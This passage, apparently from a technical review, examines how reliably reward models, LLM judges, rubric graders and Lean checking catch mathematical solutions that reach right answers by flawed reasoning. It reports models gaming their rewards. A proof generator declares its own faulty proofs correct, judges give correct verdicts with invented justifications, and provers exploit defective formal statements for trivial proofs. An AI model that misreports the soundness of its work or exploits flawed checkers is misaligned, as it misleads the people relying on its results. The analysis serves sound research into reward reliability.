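| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 |
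| *Math-Shepherd*'s own model | 31.5 | 47.0 |

These scores date from late 2024 and early 2025. General models have improved greatly since then, so the table is a poor guide to how well a current model would do. Dedicated step scorers have changed less. In a September 2026 comparison, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench result, although the paper's own method did better on MATH.

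PRMBench's overall score also covers faults that do not make reasoning incorrect, such as redundant steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's low score on redundancy, 50.4, therefore hardly matters here. Its score on missing conditions matters more, because a solution that skips an essential condition is a common kind of flawed positive. The model scored 60.3 in that category, while people scored 81.6.

Song and colleagues also found that many process reward models accept too many invalid steps. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of valid steps but recognised only 21.2% of invalid ones. As in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a model's ability to choose right answers poorly predicted its ability to find errors. Across seven process reward models, the rank correlation between the PRMBench score and accuracy in choosing the best of eight solutions was −0.05.

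### Why drawing more samples doesn't help

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows why drawing more samples can compensate for an imperfect scorer only up to a limit, even when each solution takes little compute to generate.

Suppose 30% of a model's solutions to a problem are sound, and the scorer accepts 80% of sound solutions and 10% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it accepts 240 of the 300 sound ones and 70 of the 700 unsound ones. If a program picks one of the accepted solutions at random, the chance that it is sound is 240 out of 310, or 77%. With 10,000 solutions, the program picks from about 2,400 sound and 700 unsound ones, so the chance is still 77%.

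Drawing more samples only raises the chance that the scorer accepts at least one. If it accepts none, the program picks a rejected solution, which is sound only 9% of the time. The overall chance of picking a sound solution is therefore 30% with one sample, 62% with four and 77% with 16, after which it barely changes.

In general, if p is the share of sound solutions, a the share of those that the scorer accepts, and b the share of unsound solutions that it accepts, the ceiling is

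pa ÷ [pa + (1 − p)b]

Halving the wrong acceptances in the example, from 10% to 5%, raises the ceiling to 87%, while eliminating all wrong rejections raises it only to 81%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that wrong rejections only slow the search, while wrong acceptances limit its final result. Strictly, wrong rejections leave the ceiling unchanged only if the scorer never accepts an unsound solution. Otherwise the ceiling depends on the ratio of a to b, so wrong rejections lower it too.

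Scorers with the same J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, can have different ceilings. The scorer in the example has a J of 0.7. A scorer that accepts 72% of sound solutions and 2% of unsound ones also has a J of 0.7, but its ceiling is 94%.

The ceiling is also lower on problems where fewer of the model's solutions are sound. If only 2% are sound on a harder problem, the original scorer's ceiling falls to 14%. A scorer can therefore look reliable on average and still choose mostly flawed solutions to the hardest problems.

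Real step scorers accept far more than 10% of invalid steps. Agrawal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69% of invalid steps on PRMBench and rejected 4% of valid ones. They partly blame the training data, since 73% of the steps in PRM800K are correct. They retrained the model on pairs of steps that follow the same partial solution, teaching it to score the better step higher instead of judging each step separately. In some pairs, the worse step was a later line of the same solution, placed too early to follow from the steps before it. After retraining, the model accepted 47% of invalid steps and rejected 13% of valid ones.

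On ProcessBench, the retraining mostly replaced missed errors with wrongly rejected correct solutions. On MATH problems, the retrained model found 72.6% of errors, up from 67.0%, but accepted 82.0% of correct solutions, down from 91.1%. The combined score stayed at about 77.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues found what looks like such a ceiling when they used a conventional process reward model, trained on *Math-Shepherd* data, to choose among solutions to MATH problems. The model chose a right answer 54.2% of the time with 8 solutions and 54.6% with 128, although the share of problems with at least one right answer among the solutions rose from 73.8% to 90.2%. These figures count right answers, so the ceiling for sound solutions would be lower if some of the right answers chosen came from flawed reasoning.

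The calculation assumes that the scorer only accepts or rejects solutions, but developers usually pick the solution with the highest score. This does better than the ceiling if the highest scores go mostly to sound solutions, and worse if a few unsound solutions get the highest scores. The worse result can happen. On the easiest fifth of the problems, Lightman and colleagues' outcome reward model became slightly worse at choosing right answers as the number of solutions grew, while their process reward model did not.

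Extra samples are still useful if the designer also raises the threshold. Suppose a higher threshold reduces the acceptance rates in the example from 80% and 10% to 40% and 2%. The ceiling rises from 77% to 90%, but the scorer now rejects most sound solutions, so reaching a 99% chance of accepting at least one solution takes about 32 samples instead of 13.

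## Judging whole solutions with a language model and a rubric

A language model judge reads the whole solution, usually with the problem and the correct answer, and can write an analysis before giving a verdict. A process reward model gives each step a score without an explanation.

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where judging the whole solution makes a difference. A problem asks for the area of a circle with radius 2. The solution uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π. The area, πr², is also 4π, but only because the radius is 2. A model that compares only final answers accepts the solution, while a judge that also checks the steps accepts the answer but rejects the reasoning.

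### What to give the judge

Giving a judge the correct final answer helps it catch wrong answers but not flawed positives, because their final answers match the key. Seeing the key may even make the judge more lenient. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of judges, meaning that they may ignore errors in the steps and check only the result. If the judge has a full reference solution, it can compare the steps too, but it may reject a valid method because the reference uses a different one.

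The judge's verdict also depends on its instructions. Wang, Guo and colleagues told their judges to presume that a solution's reasoning was correct unless they found a fundamental error, and to treat missing working as correct by default. A model rewarded under that instruction could get full marks for an answer with no working. Under the much stricter prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform, the judge must fail any correct answer that rests on flawed reasoning, educated guesses or gaps, and must not fill the gaps itself. A solution that skips a hard step could pass under the first prompt and fail under the second.

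Either instruction works for any problem. A rubric lists what a valid solution to one problem must contain, so someone has to write one for each problem. The verdict can be a yes or no, the number of the first wrong step, or a score. A score takes more work to interpret, but it lets the auditor decide later how strict to be. The developer can use an existing model as the judge or train one for the job. Large models judge better, but they are slow and expensive when a training run produces thousands of solutions an hour, which is the main reason to train a small one.

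### Judges that find too much fault

*FAPO* tested how well models detect flawed positives. Its test set, FlawedPositiveBench, consists of the ProcessBench solutions that have correct answers. The human experts' verdicts are the standard, and flawed solutions are the target class.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.0 | 43.8 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (step scorer) | 74.3 | 91.0 | 81.8 |
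| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4 | 97.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking first | 89.2 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking first | 85.1 | 90.8 | 87.8 |
| FAPO-GenRM-4B (trained judge) | 87.5 | 91.4 | 89.4 |

(The paper prints an F1 of 82.0 for the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, which does not match its precision and recall. The table gives the F1 calculated from them.)

Qwen3-4B-Instruct missed almost no flawed solutions, but it also flagged about 43 sound ones for every 98 flawed ones it caught. The researchers read its verdicts and those of similar models and found that the models often flagged trivial issues, such as an unsimplified fraction.

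An over-critical judge can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a solution divides by a quantity that may be zero and later leaves its answer as 2/4. A judge that rejects the solution because of the unsimplified fraction has given the correct verdict without identifying the invalid step. If training rewards only the verdict, the judge receives full reward, and the developer is again rewarding a correct answer (here "flawed") reached by incorrect reasoning. Guessing also succeeds far more often than it does on a mathematics problem, because there are only two possible verdicts.

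This seems to happen often. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller of the two step scorers from Zhang and colleagues, flagged 83.5% of the flawed solutions in FlawedPositiveBench. But when it had to identify the exact faulty step in the same kind of solution in ProcessBench, it did so only about 56% of the time. The two evaluations differ slightly in setup, but the figures suggest that about a third of its correct flags pointed to the wrong step.

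### Training a judge to find the first error

*FAPO* therefore trained its judge to identify where a solution first goes wrong. To make the training data, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters solved problems from DAPO-Math, and the researchers kept the solutions with right answers. Qwen3-32B then looked for the first error in each solution three times, and the researchers kept a solution only if all three attempts gave the same result. This filter removes inconsistent labels but keeps any mistaken label that Qwen3-32B gives all three times.

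They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these labels by reinforcement learning. The judge gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. If it correctly calls a solution flawed, it also pays a penalty for misplacing the error:

penalty = |step the judge names − step of the first error| ÷ number of steps

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the first error is at step 4. A judge that names step 4 gets a reward of 1, one that names step 9 gets 1 − 5/10 = 0.5, and one that finds no error gets −1. A correct verdict on whether the solution has an error therefore always gets a higher reward than an incorrect one, and the location matters more as the judge's verdicts improve. Because the penalty grows gradually with distance from the labeled step, a label that is off by one step does little harm. But a sound solution has no error to locate, so a judge that approves one without checking it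 still gets 1.

The trained judge, FAPO-GenRM-4B, has a higher F1 than the model that supplied its labels, which is eight times its size. Training slightly reduced the share of flawed solutions it catches, from 97.9% to 91.4%, but greatly reduced its false positives, to about 13 for every 91 flawed solutions caught.

### Scoring against a rubric

Mang and colleagues instead used a *rubric reward model*, which takes a problem, a solution and a marking scheme for that problem, and scores the solution from 0 to 10. They built it in three phases.

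First, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem. The researchers told it to use observable criteria, such as "correctly writes the distance formula", to avoid vague ones, such as "rigor", and to make each rubric accept any valid method. They suggested giving one of the ten points for identifying the goal and a strategy, six for the calculations, and three for drawing the conclusion from them. They dropped problems for which Gemini's answer disagreed with the answer key, since a model that cannot solve a problem is unlikely to write a good rubric for it.

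For the reflected-point problem, such a rubric might give one point for planning either to undo the six rounds or to find their combined effect. It might give three for working out that one round moves (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), three for showing what all six rounds do, and three for explaining how that gives the starting point. The model that undid only two rounds could not earn the three points for showing what all six do, whatever its final answer.

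In the second phase, a small model and Gemini wrote solutions to the problems, and Gemini scored them against the rubrics. The researchers sampled from the results to include many high, middling and low scores. People checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores and considered 12 too high and 7 too low.

In the third phase, a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned to imitate Gemini's analyses and scores. The researchers then improved it by reinforcement learning with the reward

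reward = 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| ÷ 10

If the model scores a solution 8 and Gemini scored it 5, the model receives a reward of 0.7. This last stage made the model's scores more accurate and more consistent across repeated scorings of the same solution.

The rubric reward model detected flawed positives with an F1 of 0.693. That was 0.312 higher than ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a process reward model, and 0.144 higher than Qwen3-4B with a prompt describing the six error categories. For the two models that give scores, the researchers used the threshold that worked best on the test, which slightly inflates both results. For both models, that meant flagging any solution that scored below full marks.

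The advantage may not come from the rubrics. Gemini wrote them, supplied the scores used to train the rubric reward model, and judged flawed positives for this part of the analysis. The rubric reward model was therefore the only one of the three trained to agree with Gemini, including where Gemini is wrong. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of learning from Gemini. They considered having Gemini score solutions without rubrics as a control, but rejected this as too expensive because scoring every step would take about 200 calls per problem. Scoring whole solutions instead would take about ten calls per problem, one for each solution, and training a second small model on those scores would show how much the rubrics add.

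Rubrics also introduce errors. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, while those trained with rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9. They stress that a better judge does not fix a rubric with the wrong criteria.

### Asking about one step at a time

A judge that reads a long solution in one go can lose track of details. Guo and colleagues built ParaStepVerifier, which sends each step to a language model as a separate question. The model sees the problem and the whole solution but decides only whether that one step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The prompt lists faults to look for, such as guessing from examples, circular reasoning and mishandled inequalities. The solution passes only if every step does. Because the questions do not depend on one another's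 answers, a program can send them all at once, which makes the method nearly as fast as a single reading.

They tested it on their olympiad-style problems, again to see how well it detected flawed solutions. The flawed solutions include proofs and solutions with wrong answers, so the figures cover more than the detection of flawed positives.

| Model used as the judge | Whole solution | Whole solution, faults named | Step by step | Step by step, faults named |
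|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 77.1 | 71.6 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 83.4 |

The last column is the full method. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly beat the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reading whole solutions (83.3), at about a tenth of the cost. But most of the gain came from naming the faults. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the longer prompt that names them accounted for 6.9 of the 7.5 points, and judging step by step without it lowered the F1. Adding a list of faults to an existing judge's prompt is therefore worth trying before paying for a call per step.

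These F1 scores overstate how well the models detect flaws, because so many of the solutions are flawed. People found flaws in 88 of the 146 solutions to problems with final answers. A detector that flagged all 146 would have an F1 of 75.2 on them, well above what QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B achieved on the full set with a plain prompt.

### A benchmark of hard cases

Wang, Guo and colleagues built PRIME to test judges on solutions that are difficult to assess. They had a range of models solve university textbook and examination problems in mathematics, science and engineering. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged each solution eight times, and the researchers kept only the solutions on which its verdicts were split. Eighteen experts then labelled the remaining 2,530 solutions, marking a solution as valid only if sound reasoning led to the correct answer.

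Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts most often, on 88.6% of solutions, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 84.3%. Reasoning before the verdict helped. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B reached 81.4%, compared with 73.1% for the version that answers directly.

Overall accuracy hides how poorly judges do on flawed positives. The researchers tested eight smaller or specialised judges on flawed positives separately, then used five of these judges to provide rewards for training two base models. The last two columns below give the trained models' average final-answer accuracy on seven test sets.

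| Judge | All of PRIME | Flawed positives only | Trained 8B model | Trained 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3% | 4.7% | 34.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% | 22.1% | 34.4% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 29.4% | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7% | 36.8% | 41.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 47.1% |

CompassVerifier accepts nearly every flawed positive, as expected of a model designed to compare final answers. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy is harder to interpret. The benchmark contains only solutions on which its verdicts were inconsistent, so it would be expected to score near 50%. It should do better on ordinary solutions.

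Judges that scored higher on PRIME produced better policies. A linear fit to the five judges' scores explains 94% of the variation in results for the smaller base model and 92% for the larger one. The reasoning part of the benchmark seems to matter, because the same judges' accuracy at marking final answers explains only about 55% and 44%. But five judges is a small sample, and the researchers left out a sixth checker, the rule-based answer matcher Math-Verify. Including it lowers the 94% and 92% to 59% and 85%. Math-Verify scored 65.9% on PRIME, but the 8-billion-parameter model trained with it reached 35.0%, more than with either of the two weakest judges, so a weak judge can evidently be worse than no language-model judge.

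The researchers also compared two rewards from the same judge, GPT-OSS-120B, one for the answer alone and one that also required sound reasoning. Requiring sound reasoning raised the average from 37.1% to 41.7% for the smaller model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for the larger. But the larger model's accuracy on SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

### Which way judges err

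Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that judges lean towards acceptance. In one study they cite, a language model marking answers to MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of the responses it should have rejected and rejected 16.2% of those it should have accepted. A weak judge scoring science answers against rubrics gave credit for 19.8% of unmet criteria and denied credit for 4.4% of met ones. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

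Most of those figures concern wrong answers, but *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) provides a little direct evidence on missing steps. It reports a manual review of 17 solutions on which its own judge and GPT-5.4 disagreed. The judge was wrong about 13, and in ten of those it had accepted a solution that left out an important step.

This is the opposite of what *FAPO* found, and of Gemini's many false flags in the study by Mang and colleagues. The instructions probably explain part of the difference. *FAPO* asked its judges to critique each solution, and Mang and colleagues asked Gemini to look for errors and even "imprecise points". A judge tends to produce what it was asked for, whether that is faults in sound work or confirmation of an answer. The studies also used different models and problems, so an auditor cannot assume that a judge will be too strict or too lenient.

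A judge's error rates can also change with the model it judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of incorrect responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, presumably because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see.

### Why a panel of judges helps less than expected

If one judge errs too often, a majority vote of several can help, but it works well only if their errors are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people per question.

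For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges are always wrong on the same questions. With k judges and an average correlation φ, the panel is worth

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that the number of judges mattered less than how strongly their errors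 were related.

These questions are short and partly a matter of opinion, so the correlation could be quite different for mathematical solutions. But the formula still applies to them, and an auditor who has hand-labelled solutions can calculate φ before paying for a panel.

### Choosing a threshold

When a judge gives scores, the auditor must decide which scores mark a solution as flawed. In the test by Mang and colleagues, the share of flawed solutions fell from 98.2% at a score of 0 to 17.6% at a score of 10, so even full marks did not guarantee sound reasoning. In an invented example with a similar pattern, a judge scores 1,000 solutions with right answers, and people then find that 360 are flawed.

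| Score | Flawed | Sound | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 4–6 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| 7–9 | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| 10 | 100 | 500 | 17% |

Each possible threshold gives a different detector:

| Flag scores below | Flaws caught | Sound solutions flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 170 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
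| 10 | 260 | 140 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

F1 and J both favour flagging everything below full marks. Yet that threshold makes 240 mistakes (100 missed flaws and 140 false flags), while a threshold of 7 makes 220. Which is better depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Flagging a score is worthwhile if

share flawed at that score > cost of a false flag ÷ (cost of a false flag + cost of a missed flaw)

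If missing a flaw and flagging a sound solution are equally bad, the right-hand side is 50%, and the auditor should flag scores below 7. If missing a flaw is twice as bad, the right-hand side is 33%, and the auditor should also flag scores of 7 to 9. A company choosing worked examples for pupils might well accept discarding more sound solutions, because it can easily generate replacements. However, 100 of the 600 solutions it keeps would still be flawed, and no threshold on this judge's scores can separate them from the rest. Removing them takes human readers or a judge that makes different mistakes.

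The threshold also has to change with the model being judged. Suppose the policy improves until only 100 of its 1,000 right answers are flawed, while flawed and sound solutions each keep the same spread of scores as before. The group with scores of 7 to 9 then contains about 25 flawed solutions and 155 sound ones. Only 14% are flawed, so flagging the group makes sense only if missing a flawed solution is more than six times as bad as flagging a sound one.

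## Checking proofs, in prose and by computer

A proof problem states its conclusion, so a model can't earn a reward by guessing it. In the earlier example, the task was to find the greatest area of a triangle with perimeter 12. A solution that assumes the triangle is equilateral gets 4√3, which matches the answer key. If the task is instead to prove that no triangle with perimeter 12 has an area above 4√3, the same solution earns no reward, because it contains no argument about the other triangles.

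A proof is harder to check than a final answer because the checker has no reference answer to compare it with. The checker must verify that each step follows from earlier ones, that the argument covers every case, and that any theorem the proof cites exists and applies. It must also verify that the proof establishes the claim in the problem, since a valid proof of a weaker claim doesn't solve the problem.

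*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 leading reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which consists of six proof problems. By early 2025, such models already had impressive results on AIME, which grades only final answers, but their USAMO proofs scored poorly.

Models have since gone far beyond olympiad problems. By autumn 2026, OpenAI had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and are the subject of a Clay Millennium Prize Problem, can blow up in finite time. It published the proof both in prose and in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they differ.

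### Training a model to grade proofs

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, to write proofs in prose using scores from a trained grader. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs and had a model write solutions. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the solutions, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a critical gap.

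The researchers trained a *verifier* to analyse a proof and give it one of these scores without seeing a reference solution. If its output follows the required layout, its reward is

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

A verifier can receive this reward in full when it gives a correct score but reports a fault that doesn't exist. *FAPO* reduced the same weakness by making its judge locate the first error. Shao and colleagues instead had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to do the same. It checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented justification can receive 0 instead of 1.

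On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed just as accurate. However, those ratings came from the meta-verifier, which also supplied part of the reward. Some of the rise could therefore reflect analyses that exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes, and expert ratings would be better evidence.

### Rewarding a model for judging its own proof

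The researchers then trained a *generator* to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. When they asked the generator to write a proof and check it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier easily found faults. They therefore required a self-assessment after every proof and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of the self-assessment

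The verifier assigns the proof score, and the quality is a rating from 0 to 1 of how accurate and justified the self-assessment is. The table shows the reward when the quality is always 1. In practice, a false claim of correctness should also lower the quality.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
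| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

For any given proof, the generator gets the highest reward by giving it the same score as the verifier. But scoring a proof as worthless brings a reward of only 0.24 even when the verifier agrees, so the generator can get a much higher reward by finding and fixing the faults before it finishes.

The weakness is that the formula measures truthfulness by agreement with the verifier. If a proof has a small gap that the verifier misses, a generator that also misses it gets 1.00, while one that reports it gets at most 0.88. The two models are likely to miss the same errors, because the researchers started the generator's training from the verifier's weights.

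### Labelling harder proofs automatically

As the generator improves, its errors become more subtle and experts take longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checks every analysis that reports a fault. An analysis counts as confirmed if most of these checks support it.

Suppose the rule requires two confirmed analyses at the lowest score before a proof is given that score. The verifier analyses a proof eight times and scores it 1 five times, 0.5 once and 0 twice. If the meta-verifier confirms both analyses that gave 0, the label is 0, although a majority vote would have given 1. If it confirms only one of the two, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the label is 1.

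The method relies on a specific fault being easier to confirm than to find. Repeating the analysis raises the chance of finding a particular gap, but it doesn't help if the verifier can never recognise that kind of gap. In that case, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next version of the verifier learns to accept the gap. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The researchers report that the labels agreed well with experts in quality checks.

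### Results on competition problems

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 highest-scoring proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, for at most 16 rounds.

Experts marked the model's best proofs. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Every proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 analyses. For the unsolved problems, the model typically identified the real faults in its own attempts.

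Shao and colleagues also report that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. That comparison is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek-AI's own verifier graded the proofs and the model had been trained to score well with that kind of verifier.

### How well other models grade proofs

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, from October 2026, found that general models still agree with experts less than experts agree with one another. The researchers inserted errors into official solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and matched each error to the number of points a grader should deduct for it on a scale from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, in which a difference of four points counts 16 times as much as a difference of one.

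Two experts reached 0.76. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, no model reached 0.70, which the researchers treat as the minimum for automatic grading. Without either, the best model reached 0.53. Asking a model 16 times and taking the most common grade helped only slightly. Gemini 3 Pro still gave about 1.4 points too many on average, so rewards based on its grades would tend to be too high.

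Gemini 3 Pro's agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when the model argued for each grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rated how fair each justification was. But this method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which open problems don't have.

These results are compatible with DeepSeek-AI's. The benchmark tests whether a verifier gives the right partial mark to a mostly correct official solution. DeepSeek-AI's search needs a verifier that finds a fault in a wrong proof at least once in 64 attempts, and it doesn't matter much whether the proof deserved three points or four.

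### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean checks proofs without relying on graders' opinions. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a part of the software called the *kernel* checks the proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses that the kernel provides certainty only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Every inference must follow from the definitions, the hypotheses and earlier results, so a miracle step or a pattern inferred from three cases cannot pass, however plausible it looks.

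If the policy itself writes the Lean proof, the reward therefore checks every step. Relative to the formal statement, flawed positives are impossible.

This holds only if the kernel has checked the complete proof. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and declare *axioms*, which are statements it accepts without proof. Before version 4.20.0, a bug also let the command "apply?" make Lean report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such cases among the proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs. They recommend using a corrected version of Lean and checking which axioms each proof depends on.

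### When the formal statement means something else

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to state that the square of any nonzero integer is positive. "Nonzero" means that x is less than 0 or greater than 0, but the translator writes "and" by mistake:

```
theorem square_positive (x : ℤ) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : x ^ 2 > 0
```

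No integer satisfies both hypotheses. The proof combines 0 < x with x < 0 to get 0 < 0, a contradiction, from which anything follows in standard logic. The proof never mentions squares, but Lean accepts it. The same argument would prove that x² is negative. Both formal theorems are true, since no integer satisfies their hypotheses, but neither supports the intended claim.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. One problem concerns an infinite word that repeats every N letters and has no shorter period. The translator wrote that no number below N is a period, but forgot to exclude 0. Every word matches itself when shifted by zero letters, so the hypotheses contradicted one another, and a model proved the theorem in a few lines without any combinatorics. CombiBench has since corrected the statement, which only needed to require the shorter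 period to be greater than 0.

Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a statement. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 4 − 24 is 0. One problem asks when t² − 12t + 180 equals 160, for t between 1 and 6. The answer is t = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In a version that uses natural numbers, Lean computes 0 + 180 = 180, so the correct answer can't be proved.

Open problems have the same risk. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved Problem 124 in a database of Paul Erdős's problems, but in a weaker form than Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the mistake in the formal statement until the system found a trivial proof. A surprisingly short proof is a good reason to reread the statement.

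### An audit of five benchmarks

To find out how common such defects are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems, which have 13 released versions with about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings. Gupta and Joshi cite this figure as evidence that faulty checkers are a problem for formal proofs too.

That figure counts findings rather than wrong statements, and most findings are warnings, for example that a divisor might be zero. Many versions share the same problems, and one statement can trigger several warnings. The checks could mechanically certify a defect in only 398 cases, for example by finding a counterexample or deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses. Half of those cases concern axioms in a single set, ProverBench.

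Defects in formal statements can raise or lower a model's score. The researchers corrected 20 problems whose formal statements were unprovable. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. In another set, the original statements were weaker than intended, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of defect can have a normal-looking average even though many individual results are meaningless.

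A designer who uses formal statements in a reward can run the same kinds of check. A program can try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses and can test the claim on small numbers. It can't determine whether a hypothesis is missing, so someone has to compare each formal statement with its informal version. Language models can help choose which statements to read first. On 92 problems with known labels, two models caught 87% and 91% of the errors, but only 30% and 24% of their flags were correct.

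### Formalising an answer before proving it

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to reward answers to ordinary mathematics problems without an answer key. The policy writes eight solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. Language models translate the problem and the candidate answer into a Lean statement, check the translation and try to prove the statement. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with that answer gets a reward of 1.

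The Lean kernel should accept no invalid proofs, but 15.5% of the answers approved by the whole pipeline were wrong (a precision of 84.5%). The researchers attribute these errors mainly to the translation of problems into Lean and the check on that translation.

In an invented example, a problem asks for the smallest positive number divisible by both 4 and 6. The correct answer is 12, but most of the solutions give 24. If the translator leaves out "smallest", the formal statement is only that 24 is divisible by 4 and 6. Lean correctly accepts a proof of that statement, and the wrong answer earns a reward.

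More attempts at a proof don't remove such errors. Going from one attempt to 16 raised the share of correct answers that the pipeline approved from about 30% to nearly 90%, but precision stayed around 85%. A language model judge approved more of the correct answers (96.1%, compared with 88.0% for the pipeline), but its precision was only 75.9%. Lean therefore made the reward more accurate, and policies trained with it did about as well on average as policies trained with an answer key.

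But the reward still depends only on the final answer. A separate model writes the Lean proof, which doesn't have to follow the steps of any of the eight solutions. The face-mask solution with "2 days in a day" would get the same reward as a sound one, because Lean would check only that 12 is the right answer.

### A proved theorem with an unchecked argument

The same gap can occur when the policy writes a full proof in prose and another model translates it into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues give a small example using the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)², from which the theorem follows at once.

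They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra to write the wrong argument as a Lean proof. It instead returned a proof with the correct factorisation, which Lean accepted. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the prose argument is still wrong.

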